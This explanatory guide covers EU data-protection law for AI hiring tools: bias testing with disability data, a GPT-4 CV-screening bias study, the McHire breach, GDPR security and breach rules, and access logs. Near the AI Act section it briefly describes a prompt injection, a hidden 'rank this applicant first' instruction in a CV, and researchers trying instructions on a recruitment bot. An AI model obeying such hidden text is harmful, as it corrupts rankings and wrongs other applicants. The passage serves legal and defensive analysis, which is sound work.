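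Many disabled applicants will not answer a question about disability, or will answer no, because they fear rejection. He et al. warn that reluctance to share sensitive data can produce sparse and biased samples. The employer could use the adjustment requests it already holds, if it can show that testing is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. But those requests would not include someone who needs no adjustment at the interview, such as a person with depression.

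Small numbers are a further problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 say they are disabled. The tool shortlists 6 of the 50, or 12%, and 190 of the other 950, or 20%. The gap is 8 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much chance alone would move it, is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 950) ≈ 0.048

or 4.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about −1 to 17 points. The tool may be shortlisting disabled applicants at less than half the rate of others, or not disadvantaging them at all. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, the interval narrows to about 5 to 11 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

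Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 50 disabled applicants. If the retailer used a random sample of 200 of the other 950 applicants, the margin of error would grow only from about 9 to 11 percentage points either way. So it can collect much less data from the larger group, as strict necessity suggests, but it needs data from almost every disabled applicant it can find.

Applicants who conceal a disability distort the result only slightly if the tool shortlists them at about the same rate as those who disclose one. If another 50 disabled people are hidden among the 950 and the tool also shortlists 6 of them, the true gap is 8.4 points instead of 8. The problem is greater if the two groups differ. For example, wheelchair users may disclose more often than people with epilepsy, and the test then provides little evidence about bias against people with epilepsy.

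Even with a large sample, a test that treats disabled applicants as one group can miss bias, because a tool may affect people with different disabilities differently. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants are disabled, and 50 of them use screen readers. The tool shortlists 20% of non-disabled applicants and 20% of the 450 disabled applicants who don't use screen readers, but only 1 of the 50 who do. The overall rate for disabled applicants is still 18.2%.

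| Group compared with non-disabled applicants | Shortlisted | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 disabled applicants | 91 (18.2%) | 1.8 points | About −2 to 5 |
| The 50 screen-reader users | 1 (2%) | 18 points | About 9 to 20 |

The overall figure looks harmless even though the tool excludes nearly everyone who uses a screen reader. The second confidence interval uses the Wilson method, which He et al. suggest for small groups.

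Splitting the data works here only because the effect is very large. If the 500 fell into ten groups of 50 and the tool shortlisted 12% of each, every group would again have an interval of about −1 to 17 points, even though the combined result was clear. The more groups the retailer examines, the more likely it is that one will also look bad by chance.

A gap in shortlisting rates does not prove unlawful discrimination. In the first example, disabled applicants are shortlisted at only 60% of the rate for other applicants, which would fail the US "80% rule", a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. He and colleagues note that EU law sets no such threshold and that courts look at the circumstances, including any justification. Even without a gap, using the tool can still be unlawful if the employer refused a blind applicant an adjustment.

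### Testing without applicants' disability data

Because of condition (a), the retailer should consider other methods before it asks real applicants about their disabilities.

**Synthetic data** are artificial records that imitate real ones. A developer can generate thousands of artificial applicants with disabilities, which provides enough records for testing but doesn't make them realistic. If nobody knows how a stroke affects people's typing, for example, the artificial records will reflect the developer's guesses. Van Bekkum notes that representative synthetic data require a sample of real sensitive data, so a developer may need the exception just to create them.

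**Paired CVs**, like those used to check how the ranking tool treats career gaps, contain no real person's data. The two CVs differ in only one detail, so any consistent difference in their scores must come from that detail. This method can detect only the signals the tester thought to include, and it cannot show how a video tool scores a stammer.

Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, a US study of the language model GPT-4. They made six versions of a researcher's CV, each with four extra credentials that implied a disability, including an award and a scholarship. One version referred to disability in general, and the others to deafness, blindness, autism, cerebral palsy and depression. GPT-4 compared each version with the original ten times for a student research job.

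The model ranked the version with extra credentials first in only a quarter of the 60 comparisons, although the credentials should have helped. After the researchers gave it written instructions to avoid bias against disabled people, it ranked that version first in 37 of the 60. The depression version did not improve and still came first in only 2 of 10.

The results show that an applicant can lose her place because her CV mentions disability, even when the mention comes with an award. They don't show how common this is, because the 60 comparisons used a single person's CV and one vacancy. A stricter test would also have included the same number of awards unrelated to disability, to check whether the model ranked CVs lower simply for having extra material. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its figures are a poor guide to the models vendors use today. But a retailer can cheaply repeat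 the test on its own tool, using a few hundred pairs of CVs and its own vacancies.

**Volunteer panels** consist of disabled people who try the tool but aren't applying for a job. They lose nothing by refusing, so their explicit consent can be valid and the organiser doesn't need Article 4a. Panels are good at finding faults. If a fault affects one in ten screen-reader users, a panel of 20 screen-reader users has an 88% chance of encountering it. But 20 people are far too few to measure an 8-point gap, and volunteers may be more used to technology than the average applicant.

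Some software can look for groups that a system treats differently without using data on anyone's protected traits. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes such a tool. In recruitment, it might show that people with long employment gaps and part-time work score badly. It would not show whether they are disabled, parents or both, but the retailer would know which group to investigate.

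| Method | Best at finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Effects of known patterns in large numbers | Patterns absent from the real sample behind it |
| Paired CVs | The effect of one detail | Signals the tester did not include |
| Volunteer panel | Faults in tests, forms and interviews | Differences in shortlisting rates |
| Search for unexplained groups | Unexpected patterns | Whether disability explains them |
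| Real applicants' data | Actual differences in results | People who don't disclose, and small groups |

It makes sense to start with paired CVs and a panel, because the retailer can have any faults they reveal corrected without asking applicants anything. If they reveal none, the retailer still doesn't know whether disabled applicants fare worse, but it can argue much more strongly that it needs real data.

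### Calculating with answers nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a result together without showing one another their data. He and colleagues worked with lawyers and InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform, to design such a protocol for hiring. It involves the employer and an independent third party, such as a research centre or a non-profit.

The applicant goes to a web page run by the third party and can state whether she is disabled. Suppose she says yes, which the system codes as 1. The third party draws a random number, say 738, sends 739 to the employer and keeps −738. It then deletes her original answer. The two stored numbers add to 1, but neither number alone is enough to work out her answer if the random number comes from a large enough range.

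If an applicant declines to answer, the third party splits a dummy value of −1 in the same way, so the employer cannot tell who answered. The two organisations' computers then combine the numbers in encrypted form, check which group each applicant belongs to, and match this with the employer's record of who was successful. The output contains only aggregate figures, such as "12% of disabled applicants shortlisted".

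InfoJobs ran the calculation on 1,778,532 applications that 687,638 people made between January and June 2024. The calculation took about 46 minutes. In a separate test on artificial data, the protocol's results matched those of an ordinary calculation almost exactly. A data scientist, with help from colleagues, built the system and its dashboard in about five months. Most of the work went into joining data sources and making the results understandable. The team could not settle on thresholds for automatic alerts.

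The trial used age and gender, which users had already given the platform, and InfoJobs itself acted as the third party. It therefore shows that the calculation works at scale, but not that applicants will tell a third party they don't know about their disabilities. The privacy guarantee also holds only if the employer and the third party follow the protocol and don't secretly combine their numbers. Even then, totals can reveal individual results. If only one disabled person applied, "0% shortlisted" reveals her result, so the system needs a minimum group size.

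He and colleagues rely on explicit consent instead of the AI Act. The applicant gives her consent to the third party only after she knows the outcome of her application, and the employer never learns what she chose. This removes much of the pressure that normally makes applicants' consent invalid. No authority has approved the arrangement, and He and colleagues say it is still unclear who could serve as the third party. If the consent is valid, condition (d) does not apply, because nobody is relying on Article 4a.

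If the employer relied on Article 4a instead, the protocol would probably breach condition (d), because the third party reads each answer before splitting it and so has access to the data. The third party could not rely on Article 4a itself, since it is neither a provider nor a deployer. A version that split the answer on the applicant's device would fit better, because each organisation would receive only a meaningless number. It is unsettled whether sending such a number still counts as transmitting health data.

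For a retailer with 4,000 applications a year, five months of development is hard to justify when two analysts can do the comparison on a separate computer. The protocol would be more useful to a group of employers with the same tool. Under condition (d), they can't pool their applicants' disability data, but a joint calculation could give them the total. If 20 employers each had the figures from the first example, they would together have 1,000 disabled applicants. The interval, which was about −1 to 17 points for one employer, would narrow to about 6 to 10 points.

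## The McHire breach: encryption, authentication and breach notices

An employer that stores disability data, whether to test a tool for bias or to book an interpreter, has to keep outsiders from reading it. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that they could open the records of people who had applied to McDonald's through McHire, a hiring platform run by Paradox.ai. McHire was mainly a US system, so the GDPR probably did not cover most of these records. But employers in the EU buy similar products, and the researchers and the company both published enough detail to apply the GDPR's security rules to the case.

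### How two outsiders got in

Applicants on McHire chat with a bot named Olivia, which collects their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. According to *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, the researchers' own account on ian.sh, 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the platform.

McHire's staff login accepted "123456" as both username and password, which made the researchers administrators of a test restaurant. That access alone showed them no real applicants, but the system also failed to check whether a person requesting an applicant's record was entitled to see it. It identified each applicant by a serial number. The researchers' own test application had a number just above 64 million, and requesting a lower number returned a stranger's name, email address, phone number and address. The response also contained a token they could have used to log in as that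 applicant and read the applicant's chat.

The researchers said they could access the data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says the researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained details of candidates, all in the United States. The company also said that most of the chat records did not belong to a candidate in its system, so 64 million may overstate the number of people. It took full responsibility, saying that nobody had logged into the test account since 2019 and that it should have closed the account. Its penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a system, had missed the second flaw.

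Paradox.ai also said that no sensitive information, such as US social security numbers, was exposed. Neither account mentions health data. But an applicant might well tell a recruitment bot that she is deaf and needs an interpreter, and the GDPR treats that information as more sensitive than her social security number.

Eight days after the company's statement, Krebs on Security (2025) reported a separate problem. Malware on the device of a Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam had stolen hundreds of passwords, including a seven-digit one he had used for the accounts of several large clients. A computer making a billion guesses a second would try all ten million seven-digit combinations in a hundredth of a second. The company answered that few of the passwords still worked, and that since 2020 it had required a central login with a second step, such as a code from a phone. However, the malware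 had also stolen a cookie from that central login, which in some configurations lets a thief skip the second step.

### What Article 32 requires

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to provide a level of security appropriate to the risk. They must take into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and how likely and how severe the harm to people would be. The article lists four examples of measures, to be used "as appropriate":

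- pseudonymisation and encryption
- keeping systems confidential, intact, available and resilient
- restoring data quickly after an incident
- testing the measures regularly

An employer that leaves some data unencrypted is therefore not automatically in breach of the GDPR. It would struggle to defend that choice for a list of candidates' disabilities, because encryption is cheap and a leak can cause serious harm. Cost would be an even weaker excuse for leaving the McHire test account open, since closing an unused account costs almost nothing. *Security flaw in McDonald's AI recruitment system exposes data*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, also reports that the account had no second login step.

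A breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The Court of Justice established this in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (Case C-340/21, 2023), after hackers broke into the Bulgarian tax agency and data on more than six million people appeared on the internet. One of them sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone would misuse her data. The Court held that national judges must examine the actual measures and the risks they were meant to address, but that in a claim for compensation the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. It added that fear of misuse can itself be compensable damage if the claimant shows that she suffered it.

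An employer with careful security can therefore win such a case even after a successful attack. An employer in McDonald's position would find it hard, because its vendor has said publicly that the account should not have existed. Certificates would help only a little. Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had passed two recognised security audits, but the weak password remained in place for six years. The company told Krebs on Security that in 2019 it had not held its contractors to its internal standards. An employer that relies on a vendor's certificate should check whether it covers contractors and test accounts.

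Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's considered the effect limited because the researchers viewed only five records. The small number matters for compensation, which only people who suffer damage can claim. It matters much less under Article 32, which concerns how well the system protected everyone whose record it held.

### Why encrypted disks would not have helped

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the key. The protection it gives depends on where the system decrypts the data and who holds the key.

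| Type of encryption | What it protects against | Who can decrypt | Effect on a logged-in intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | Someone intercepting the connection | The user's browser and the server | None, because the intruder is at one end of the connection |
| At rest | Theft of a disk or backup | The server, automatically | None, because the server decrypts whatever the intruder requests |
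| Field-level | Someone copying the database, or a user with no right to that field | Whoever controls that field's key | Blocks access if the system checks the user's rights before it decrypts |

Even if Paradox.ai had encrypted every disk, the researchers would have seen the same records, because the server would have treated them as staff and decrypted each record before sending it. Closing the account or requiring a second login step would have kept them out of that account. Checking that each requested record belonged to the user's own restaurant would have stopped them even after they had logged in. Long random record numbers would have made guessing impractical, but without that check, anyone who came across a valid number could still have used it.

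If the vendor holds the key to an encrypted field, its staff and any intruder who takes over its systems can read the field. If the employer holds the key instead, the vendor cannot read the field, and its software cannot search or rank by it. That restriction would be inconvenient for work experience but is an advantage for disability data.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. What counts as "state of the art" under Article 32 is therefore likely to change. An employer that keeps health data for years should plan its move to the newer standards now, because a thief can copy encrypted files today and decrypt them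 once a weakness becomes usable.

### Protecting one disability field

Suppose 200 of the retailer's 4,000 applicants ask for an adjustment. The retailer needs one field for these requests, with entries such as "German Sign Language interpreter, 30 extra minutes". It could protect the field as follows:

1. The application form stores the entry in a separate table under a random code, and a different database links the codes to the applicants' names.
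2. The system encrypts each entry with its own key. A master key, which the retailer controls and keeps outside the vendor's database, encrypts all the other keys.
3. The employee who arranges adjustments logs in with a password and a physical security key. The system checks that she is responsible for this applicant's vacancy and then decrypts that one entry.
4. The recruiter sees a 90-minute appointment and a note that an interpreter will attend. The ranking tool has no access to the field.

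An intruder with a recruiter's password then learns nothing from the field. If he takes over the session of the employee who arranges adjustments, he can read the requests for her vacancies, perhaps 12 of the 200. The retailer controls which employees have this access through permissions and records what they open in logs.

If the system encrypts only the 200 adjustment requests and leaves the field empty for the other 3,800 applicants, a thief can see who asked for an adjustment without decrypting anything. The system should store an encrypted entry of the same length for all 4,000 applicants. It should also use randomised encryption, which gives a different result each time it encrypts the same value. Otherwise every "yes" in a yes-or-no field looks identical once encrypted, and a thief who finds one value 200 times and another 3,800 times can guess which one means "yes".

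The retailer also needs a safe copy of the master key. Article 32 covers availability as well as confidentiality, and if the retailer loses the key the week before an interview, it can't read the entry and won't know to book the interpreter. Later, the retailer can destroy an entry's key to make that entry unreadable, including in old backups.

The best test repeats what the researchers did. A tester logs in as a recruiter at one branch, requests the record of an applicant at another, and checks that the system denies access. The retailer can automate this test and run it after every software update. An annual penetration test may miss the fault for years, as it did at Paradox.ai.

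### Pseudonymised data and the company that receives it

Storing requests under random codes is a form of pseudonymisation. The data no longer identify a person without additional information, which the employer keeps separately and protects. Outsiders must not be able to recalculate the codes. If the employer generates them by applying a fixed public formula to email addresses, anyone with a list of addresses can run the formula and match the results.

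The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (January 2025), whose public consultation has closed, treat pseudonymisation as a way to reduce risk and stress that pseudonymised data remain personal data. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) explains that this applies to any data that someone could attribute to a person by using additional information.

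The Court of Justice took a narrower view eight months later in *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each author's name with a code that only the SRB could match to the name. Several authors complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte.

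The Court held that the comments were personal data for the SRB, but not necessarily for Deloitte. They are personal data for a recipient only if it can realistically identify the people who wrote them, including by combining the comments with other information. The SRB still had to tell those people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty applies when the controller collects the data and depends on whether the controller itself can identify the people concerned. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

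If the retailer sends a consultant a list of codes and adjustments to plan next year's budget, the list remains health data for the retailer but may not be personal data for the consultant. That changes if one entry reads "Paralympic fencer, applied to the Bonn branch", because the consultant could find the applicant's name with a web search. A vendor that hosts the whole applicant database, as Paradox.ai did, can match every code to an applicant, so it cannot rely on the judgment. In all these cases, the retailer has to tell applicants who receives their data.

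The Commission proposed in November 2025 to write a similar rule into the GDPR's definition of personal data. White reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that this "would significantly narrow the concept". The Council's position of October 2026 keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, would have had the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively stops a recipient from identifying people. It also described pseudonymisation as a possible security measure that is not always necessary, as is already the case under Article 32.

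### The 72-hour clock

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. No report is required if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people. A processor must inform the controller without undue delay, but has no 72-hour limit.

Under the EDPB's guidelines on breach notices, a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and it may investigate briefly first. A vague warning therefore does not start the notification period, but a message with a stranger's record attached does. If the researchers' first message had contained such evidence and the GDPR had applied, the employer's timetable would have looked like this.

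| Local time in 2025 | Event | Time since the report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 June, 17:46 | Researchers inform Paradox.ai and McDonald's | 0 |
| 18:24 | McDonald's confirms receipt and asks for technical details | 38 minutes |
| 19:31 | The password no longer works | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Tuesday 1 July, 22:18 | Paradox.ai confirms that it has fixed both flaws | 28 hours 32 minutes |
| Thursday 3 July, 18:00 | The 72 hours end | About 72 hours |

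The period ends at 18:00 because EU rules on time limits do not count the hour in which the event happens. Weekends count, so an employer that learns of a breach on Friday evening has until Monday evening. The employer can send an incomplete notice and add details later. In this case, it could have reported that five people were affected, that the total was possibly up to 64 million, and that an investigation was under way.

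A McDonald's franchisee that hires its own staff would probably be a controller, alone or jointly with McDonald's. Unless their agreement settles who sends the notice, hundreds of restaurants may each have to report the same breach.

Whether the employer has to report the breach depends on whether anyone besides the researchers got in. The researchers' access to five people's details was a breach, although a flaw that nobody has used is not. If they were the only intruders and deleted what they had downloaded, there may have been no real risk to those five people. Citing its records, Paradox.ai said nobody else had used the test account. But according to ian.sh, anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have exploited the second flaw. An employer would therefore need the vendor to check requests from all accounts, and should report the breach if the vendor cannot do so within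 72 hours.

Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected, in plain language and without undue delay, if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. It sets no deadline in hours. The controller need not tell them if encryption made the data unreadable to the intruder, or if later measures have removed the high risk. For example, a retailer that loses a copy of the encrypted disability field for 200 applicants, but not the keys, need not notify them. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, a public announcement is enough.

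### The proposed changes

The Commission wants to relax the duty to notify the authority of breaches. LexBlog (2025) explains that a controller would have to report only breaches "likely to result in a high risk" and would have 96 hours instead of 72. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* points out that the high-risk threshold already applies to telling individuals. The conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* report that the EDPB and the EDPS support both changes.

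The member states have been less consistent about the deadline. The May draft accepted the higher threshold but appears to have restored the 72-hour deadline. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the October position proposes 96 hours. That position would also have controllers report through a national entry point in each member state, whereas the Commission wanted a single EU portal.

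| Breach | Report to the authority now? | Tell candidates? | Report under the high-risk threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals an encrypted laptop, and the key and a backup are safe | No | No | No |
| Researchers view five people's contact details, and logs rule out anyone else | Probably not | No | No |
| A stranger copies 4,000 names and email addresses | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
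| A stranger copies 200 names with their adjustment requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reform would thus make little difference to a breach that clearly involves health data, but it would matter more when the employer misjudges the risk. At present the authority learns about the third breach in the table and can order the employer to inform candidates, for example because some of the email addresses belong to a sheltered workshop for disabled people. Under the new threshold, an employer that considers the risk moderate would tell nobody, and nobody could correct a misjudgment unless the breach came to light some other way. The May draft would have reduced this danger slightly by requiring employers to keep documenting every breach and having the EDPB list the circumstances that create a high risk. Supporters can answer that authorities would spend less time on trivial reports. None of this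 is law yet, so the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply.

### Cybersecurity under the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attempts to extract confidential information from it.

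| | Article 32 GDPR | Article 15 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | Personal data, in any kind of system | The AI system and its results |
| Responsible | Controller and processor | Provider |
| Applies to recruitment tools | Now | From 2 December 2027, if high-risk |

A candidate who hides the instruction "rank this applicant first" in white text on her CV is attacking the tool's output, which falls mainly under Article 15 of the AI Act. Carroll and Curry tried something similar by giving Olivia instructions of their own, but the bot seemed able to give only preset replies. They succeeded instead by reading records through an ordinary database request, which did not involve the AI or change any result. A provider could hardly call its cybersecurity appropriate with such a password on the administrators' login, but Article 15 barely addresses who may read an applicant's file, which Article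 32 of the GDPR covers directly.

A bot that scores personality tests or filters applicants would be high-risk and have to meet both requirements. Only Article 32 applies to an interview scheduler outside the high-risk rules.

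## Who opened the file: access permissions and access logs

Encryption and login checks keep outsiders away from candidates' data, but they do little to prevent misuse by staff who are already logged in. The European Court of Human Rights case *I v. Finland* (2008) concerned a nurse with HIV who suspected that her colleagues had read her medical record. She lost in the Finnish courts because nobody could establish who had opened it.

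### The nurse who could not prove it

From 1989 the nurse worked in the eye clinic of a Finnish public hospital, where she was also a patient of the infectious diseases clinic. All hospital staff could open the patient register, which contained diagnoses. In early 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness. She told her doctor, and that summer the hospital allowed only the clinic treating her to open her records and registered her under a false name. It later did not renew her contract.

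In 1996 she asked the regional authority to find out who had read her record. The hospital could not tell, because its system kept only the last five consultations of a file, usually listed the department instead of the person, and deleted these entries once the file went back to the archive. When she sued, the appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks but found no firm evidence that anyone had opened her record unlawfully. It ordered her to pay more than €5,000 towards the other side's legal costs.

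The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of her right to private life. In its view, the Finnish courts had made her prove a leak that the hospital's own poor records made almost impossible to prove. She would have been in a better position if the hospital had restricted access to the staff treating her or logged everyone who opened her file. The decisive point was that the system did not meet Finnish data protection law, which already required the hospital to secure its records. Being able to claim compensation after a leak was not enough, because she was entitled to "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access in the first place.

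She received €8,000 for non-material damage, €5,771.80 for the costs she had to pay the hospital, and €20,000 for her own legal expenses. She got nothing for lost earnings, the sale of her home or the private detective she had hired, because the Court found no sufficient causal link.

The Court considered safeguards particularly important because she worked where she was treated. An internal job applicant is in much the same position. If a shop assistant applies for promotion and asks for extra time because of dyslexia, her request goes into a system that her current manager may use. An outside applicant who gets the job will also work with people who could have read her file.

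The judgment binds states, so a candidate cannot rely on it directly against a private retailer. Its standard of excluding "any possibility" of unauthorised access is also stricter than the appropriate security that the GDPR requires. But since the case about the hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the controller must prove in a compensation claim that its security was appropriate, so the lack of a log is now mainly a problem for the employer.

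### A duty the GDPR never spells out

The GDPR does not mention access logs, probably because it lets security measures depend on the risk. An employer could argue instead that the legislature left them out on purpose, since the EU directive on police data, adopted on the same day, expressly requires them.

Article 5(1)(f) requires personal data to be protected against unauthorised processing, which includes reading. Article 5(2) requires the employer to be able to demonstrate this protection, and Article 32 mentions regular testing of security measures. If an employer promises candidates that only one employee reads their adjustment requests, it can hardly demonstrate or test this without recording who opens them. A small firm with three requests in a locked drawer may manage without a log, but a retailer with 200 requests and dozens of users will struggle to justify not having one.

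Section 22(2) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lists possible safeguards for special-category data, including measures that show who entered, changed or removed the data, but it does not mention who read them. For bias testing, condition (c) of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* requires "strict controls and documentation of the access". If two analysts run the test, the retailer should record when it authorised them and what confidentiality duties they have. The wording does not clearly require a log entry each time they open the data, but making one is safest.

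### The Haga fine: a log that nobody read

In 2018 the Haga hospital in The Hague investigated who had opened a Dutch celebrity's medical record. It found that 197 employees had, 85 of them without authorisation (the hospital first reported 100). Unlike the Finnish hospital, it logged every action. The Dutch data protection authority still fined it €460,000 for breaching Article 32 of the GDPR, and gave its reasons in *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2019).

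The hospital was at fault for letting staff open patient records with just a username and password and for hardly ever checking its logs. From January to October 2018, it checked the celebrity's file on its own initiative and six others because patients or employees asked. It planned to check six randomly chosen files a year and argued that checking more would be too much work. For each line of the log, someone had to find out whether the user belonged to the patient's treatment team. The hospital roughly estimated that a full check of one file took 16 to 24 hours.

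The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considered six files far too few for a hospital with 28,500 admissions and 158,000 first outpatient visits a year. It did accept Haga's proposal to check, every week, all access through its emergency procedure, which let staff open a file without the usual permission if they gave a reason.

In 2021 the District Court of The Hague reduced the fine to €350,000, partly because the hospital had since introduced two-factor login and more checks (Holst, Advokater, *GDPR decisions*, 2021). The Dutch authority fined a second hospital, OLVG, €440,000 for the same two failings (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records*).

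The Haga decision interprets Article 32 in light of Dutch health care standards, which do not bind a retailer. A retailer also holds far less health data than a hospital. But the reasoning applies to any employer that keeps a log, since someone has to read the log to spot a colleague who opened a file out of curiosity.

### H&M and the 50 managers

Even a well-reviewed log is of little use if too many people have permission to read the data. Since at least 2014, supervisors at H&M's service centre in Nuremberg had held talks with employees returning from holiday or sick leave, and had often recorded their symptoms and diagnoses. Up to 50 other managers could read some of these notes, and the company used them in decisions about people's jobs. The practice became known in October 2019, when a configuration error let the whole company read the notes for several hours.

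Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined H&M €35.3 million. His press release, republished as the European Data Protection Board's *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020), names no GDPR article. He also objected to the collection and use of the notes, so the share of the fine that relates to the notes' 50 readers is unknown. A perfect access log would not have prevented the problem, because it would have shown managers using permissions the company had given them.

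### Permissions for a recruitment system

The retailer with 4,000 applicants and 200 adjustment requests could give each role the following permissions.

| Role | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Applications and scores for her own vacancies, length of the interview, practical arrangements | The adjustment request |
| Hiring manager | Shortlisted applications for his vacancy, interview times, practical arrangements | The adjustment request, other vacancies |
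| Adjustments officer | Name, interview date and adjustment request | CV, score, interview notes |
| Vendor engineer | Invented test data, and a real record only when the retailer approves it for a particular fault | The adjustment request |
| Ranking model | Qualifications and relevant experience | Name, adjustment request, calendar, free-text notes |

Before opening an applicant's file, the system should check both the recruiter's job title and whether she is working on that applicant's vacancy. Her access should end when she moves to another vacancy. The practical arrangements should come from a fixed list, such as "interpreter attends" or "step-free room", because a free-text box would soon fill with the kind of notes that H&M's supervisors wrote. Even "interpreter attends" reveals something about the applicant's health, but the interviewers need to know about the arrangement.

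Vendor engineers' access needs tight limits because their accounts often reach many customers' data. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch SA fines Transavia for poor personal data security* describes how a hacker took over two accounts in the airline's IT department in 2019. The accounts gave him access to several systems and potentially to the data of 25 million passengers, and he downloaded the data of 83,000 people. An engineer's access should therefore expire automatically, for example after two hours.

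An AI assistant that answers recruiters' questions should retrieve data with the permissions of the recruiter who is asking. If it can read every field, it may tell a recruiter who asks why a candidate has a 90-minute slot that she is deaf, even though the recruiter has no permission to open her adjustment request.

If the adjustments officer is ill the day before an interview, someone still has to confirm the interpreter. The retailer can copy Haga's emergency procedure and let a named deputy open the request after giving a reason. The system should then alert whoever reviews the log.

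### What a log entry should contain

The Dutch health-care standard requires logs to record at least five facts about each event: what happened, when, whose record it was, who the user was, and on whose behalf the user acted. The retailer's entries could also include the reason and the result.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 12 October 2026, 10:42:07 |
| User | Employee 0417, adjustments officer |
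| Acting for | Herself |
| Record | Applicant 2291, adjustment request |
| Action | Read |
| Reason | Arrange interview, vacancy 88 |
| Result | Allowed |

If an AI assistant opens a record, "User" should name the assistant and "Acting for" the recruiter who asked the question. Otherwise the log will contain thousands of entries by the assistant without showing which recruiter it was acting for.

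The log entry leaves out the content of the request and gives the reason as "Arrange interview" instead of "Book sign-language interpreter". A reader can still infer that the candidate asked for an adjustment, because the officer normally opens this field only for people who did. Access to the log therefore needs to be restricted too, and the people whose actions it records must not be able to edit it.

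The log should also cover changes, refused attempts, searches and exports. A recruiter can export a list of 4,000 applicants without opening a single file, so a log of opened files would miss the export.

### Who reviews the log, and how often

The GDPR sets no interval for reviews. This timetable would suit the retailer, and its weekly check follows the one the Dutch authority accepted for emergency access at Haga.

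| What to review | How often | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Refused attempts and large exports | Automatic alert, checked the same day | Information security officer |
| Every opening of an adjustment request, and all emergency and vendor access | Weekly | Data protection officer or internal auditor |
| Ordinary applications opened by staff with no role in the vacancy | Monthly | Data protection officer or internal auditor |
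| The permissions themselves | Every three months | Head of recruitment, with the security officer |
| One candidate's file | As soon as she complains | Someone not involved in her application |

The weekly review is manageable. If staff open each of the 200 requests five times, the log gains 1,000 entries a year, or about 19 a week. The software already records who works on which vacancy, so it can do the comparison Haga's staff had to do by hand, and the reviewer can concentrate on the exceptions. The adjustments officer should not review the log, because most of the entries are her own.

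Access logs are also personal data about the employees who use the system. The retailer has to tell them about the logging, and shouldn't use logs kept for security to measure how quickly recruiters work. In Germany, the works council has a say in introducing such monitoring.

### What a candidate can learn from the log

In *Pankki S* (Case C-579/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how much of this information a person can demand. J.M., an employee and customer of a Finnish bank, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. The bank later dismissed him. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked who had looked at his data, when and why.

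The bank explained the reason but withheld the names. Someone with J.M.'s surname owed money to a customer whom J.M. advised, and the internal auditors had wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor. They had ruled out a conflict of interest.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitled a man to the dates and purposes of consultations of his personal data. The GDPR applied to his request even though the consultations took place before the regulation came into application. The names of the employees who consulted the data were treated differently because they were also those employees' personal data. People have a right to know the recipients of their data, but staff who act under the employer's authority and on its instructions are not "recipients". A person can obtain their names only if this is essential for exercising her rights effectively, and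 the employer must take the employees' rights into account.

J.M. doubted the bank's explanation but did not claim that the employees had acted without instructions. The Court said he could take his doubts to the data protection authority, which can order the bank to provide the information needed to check his complaint.

If the deaf candidate in Cologne asks who has read her request for an interpreter, the insurer can list when and why it was read, such as "12 October, to arrange your interview" and "19 October, to confirm the interpreter". The insurer does not normally have to name the adjustments officer.

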